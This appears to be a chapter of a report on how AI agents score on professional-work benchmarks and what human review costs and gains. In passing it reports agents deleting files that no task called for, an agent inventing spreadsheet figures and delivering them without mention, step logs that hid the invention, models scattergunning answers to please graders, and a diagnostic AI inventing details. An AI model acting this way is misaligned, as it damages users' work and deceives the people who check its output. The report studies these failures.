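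The revised test gives no credit for such answers. It has 240 tasks, and Mercor added information to the files so that each task has one clear answer. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version in September with 68.6%, and by 22 November Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. All the scores below come from that page except the Remote Labor Index score, which dates from July.

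| Test | Tasks | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | 240 in banking, consulting and law | 84.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Harvey LAB | 1,749 in 24 areas of legal practice | 27.4% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| RedlineBench | 140 in contract negotiation | 49.5% | Grok 4.7 |
| APEX-Accounting | 100 in accounting | 71.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| τ³-Banking | 97 in bank customer support | 59.8% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
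| GDPval | 213 from 44 occupations | 88.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 16.1% | Claude Fable 5 |

Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents but only 27.4% on Harvey LAB, although both tests include legal work. One likely reason is that Harvey LAB grades finished memos and marked-up contracts, while most APEX-Agents tasks need only a short answer. But scores on Harvey LAB are rising quickly. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* lists two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 at 9.4% and GPT-5.4 at 1.2%. A law firm choosing an agent to draft contracts would learn more from Harvey LAB than from APEX-Agents.

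τ³-Banking comes closest to testing authority to act. The agent has to follow about 700 policy documents, and the test grades what it actually does, such as how it resolves a dispute or changes an account. The best model fails about 40% of the time, though with so few tasks the margin of error is about eight points either way.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had already completed, half of which took the freelancers more than 11.5 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects at launch in October 2025. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the figure reached 16.1% in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that judges could assess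 only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model that achieved this score. If the model had failed the other 22 projects, its score would have been 14.6%.

That low score is weak evidence about law or finance, because many of the projects are in fields such as architecture, game development and video. The high scores on other tests also call for caution. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect progress on these tests to go with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A real client may say only "sort out this contract", which leaves the task undefined.

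### Rare disasters behind a good average

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI, relies more on professional judgement than on right answers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the model's work and a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed on the better work only 71% of the time.

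At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 88.3% in Mercor's own run on the published tasks, so its score is not exactly comparable with OpenAI's figure. The same model scored 75.8% on a version to which Mercor added 132 new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, and developers may also have trained their models on the published ones.

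A dangerous diagnosis and an ugly slide each count as one loss in these comparisons. To measure how serious the losses were, Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5's losing work. The experts rated about 29% of this work as bad or catastrophic. That includes the roughly 3% they rated as catastrophic, a category that covered wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, up to about 1.8% of all its work was catastrophic. If each catastrophe cost $40,000, the expected cost would be up to about $730 per task, twice the $361 average cost of a professional's time.

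Professionals make catastrophic mistakes too, and the study did not count theirs, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 was more dangerous than a person. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but winning a larger share of comparisons would not show that, because a model could gain ten points by improving its formatting.

None of the original tasks in APEX-Agents called for deleting a file, but agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs. GPT-5.2 did so 21 times, or about once in 180 runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. A firm choosing between the two by pass rate alone would have chosen GPT-5.2, which had a pass rate of 23.0%, compared with 18.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

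### Why passing half the time is not enough

An agent that passes half its attempts could be reliable on half its tasks and fail the rest. In that case, a firm could find out which tasks the agent does well and let it do those alone. But the agent could also have an even chance of passing each task. It would then pass a given task four times in a row only about 6% of the time, and no task would be safe for it to do alone.

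Real agents fall somewhere in between. When Vidgen and colleagues ran each task eight times, Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of tasks at least once but only 13.4% all eight times. If it had an independent 24% chance of passing on each attempt, it would almost never have passed a task all eight times, so it did some tasks dependably. But it passed nearly a quarter of tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

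On the revised test, GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent of the leading models in September, passing 56.3% of tasks in all four runs. Bennett and colleagues found that agents were inconsistent partly because they only sometimes searched the project's messages for the instruction that settled an ambiguity. A firm therefore learns little about an agent's next run on a task from one good result.

In GDPval, reviewing a piece of work cost $86 on average. If a reviewer catches 70% of failures, then by the rule in the second section, an agent that fails half the time is worth reviewing whenever a failure would cost more than about $250. For an agent that passes 84.2% of tasks, the threshold is still only about $780. Some test failures would cost a client nothing, but many errors in filings and payments would cost far more than $780. A job made up of several such tasks would also fail more often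 than a single task, because errors compound.

### The limits that checking puts on speed

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out how much time an expert saves by trying the model first, checking its work and redoing the task if the work is not good enough. If H is the time the expert needs to do the task alone, R the review time, M the model's time and w the share of the model's work that is good enough, the expected time is

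M + R + (1 − w) × H.

Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's output. The model took only a few minutes, so using it saves time if it wins more than about 27% of comparisons (109 ÷ 404). GPT-4o won only 12.5% and would have made experts slower. GPT-5 won 39% and would have made them only about 1.12 times as fast, even though it worked 90 times as fast as they did.

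If 85% of the work were good enough, the expert would be about 2.4 times as fast and would spend nearly two-thirds of her remaining time on review. Even a perfect model would make her at most 3.7 times as fast if she kept checking everything, so the pressure to drop review grows as agents improve. The figures assume that an expert always recognises inadequate work and has to redo it completely. The real saving could be smaller if she misses an error, or larger if she needs only ten minutes to fix one.

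### Agents and freelancers on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared people and agents on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three freelancers did each task, and so did four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

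The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. Freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two versions of OpenHands cost $0.94 and $2.39.

Some of the failures would have been hard to notice. One agent had to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet but could not read them, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another agent struggled to read the company reports the user had supplied and searched the web for other copies.

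The researchers' software turned each agent's activity into a readable list of steps, but the steps often repeated the user's instructions. When an agent invented entries for five receipts, the list still showed the step as extracting the data. A supervisor who read only the list would have approved the work, but comparing one receipt with the spreadsheet would probably have exposed the invented entries.

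This study's often-cited 68.7% gain in efficiency when humans and agents share the work comes from a single demonstration, not a trial. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the folders. A person then collected the files, and the agent did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The demonstration shows that a little human help at the right step can let an agent complete a task it had failed, but the percentage can't be used to estimate what a firm would save.

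The study also found that freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who did not use it. Those who had it do the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. But only about a quarter of the 48 freelancers' workflows involved AI, and in a quarter of those, AI did the whole task. The slowdown is therefore based on about three people, who may have been less skilled.

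GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are well behind the models that lead today's tests, so the gap in success rates is probably out of date. Invented data may be a more lasting problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that training can encourage it by rewarding an agent for producing an output without checking how the agent produced it. The scattergunning that Mercor found in 2026 has a similar cause, since the models were producing what the grader rewarded.

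### A diagnostic AI under a physician's supervision

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of a more deliberate way to divide work between an AI system and a physician. The system, g-AMIE, questions a patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second model checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it. Afterwards, g-AMIE writes up the case, with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads these when she has time, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

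In a randomised study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario went to g-AMIE, to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same rules. More experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had handled them, and independent physicians rated the results.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
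|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, according to software | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Supervising g-AMIE took physicians about 40% less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. This is useful for clinics with too few doctors, because the physician still makes the final decision but does not have to conduct the interview.

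Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the clinicians. Physicians normally discuss a diagnosis while they take a history, and those in the study had no training in withholding it or working by text. The patients were also played by actors, who had no illness that could get worse after a wrong decision, so the study measured the quality of advice rather than patient outcomes.

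### When a reviewer makes good work worse

The supervising physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse on average. They improved the diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in about 13.

Some of this may reflect the grading. Physicians often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by cutting its reasons for a diagnosis, and a rater could mark down a shorter note even if the patient would have received the same care. The physicians also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented. The supervising physicians complained that they could not contact the patient, which might be how they would resolve a doubt in a real clinic.

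But reviewers can lower accuracy even when they are better than chance at spotting errors. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, she corrects ten answers and spoils four. If it is right in 95, she corrects two or three and spoils almost five. She lowers overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time.

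A less accurate reviewer reaches that point at a much lower level of AI accuracy. The clinicians in Choudhury's experiment rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16% of the correct ones. If every rejection reversed a yes-or-no answer, they would lower the accuracy of any AI that was right more than about 76% of the time.

Counting answers this way treats all errors as equal. If a physician delays treatment of a rash in five patients but prevents one fatal overdose, the review is clearly worthwhile despite the worse average. A clinic could get more of the benefit by letting physicians stop any plan that looks dangerous, but asking them to get a second opinion before they replace a diagnosis with their own.

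Review is also more likely to help if the reviewer has information the AI lacks, as a physician would if she could examine g-AMIE's patients.
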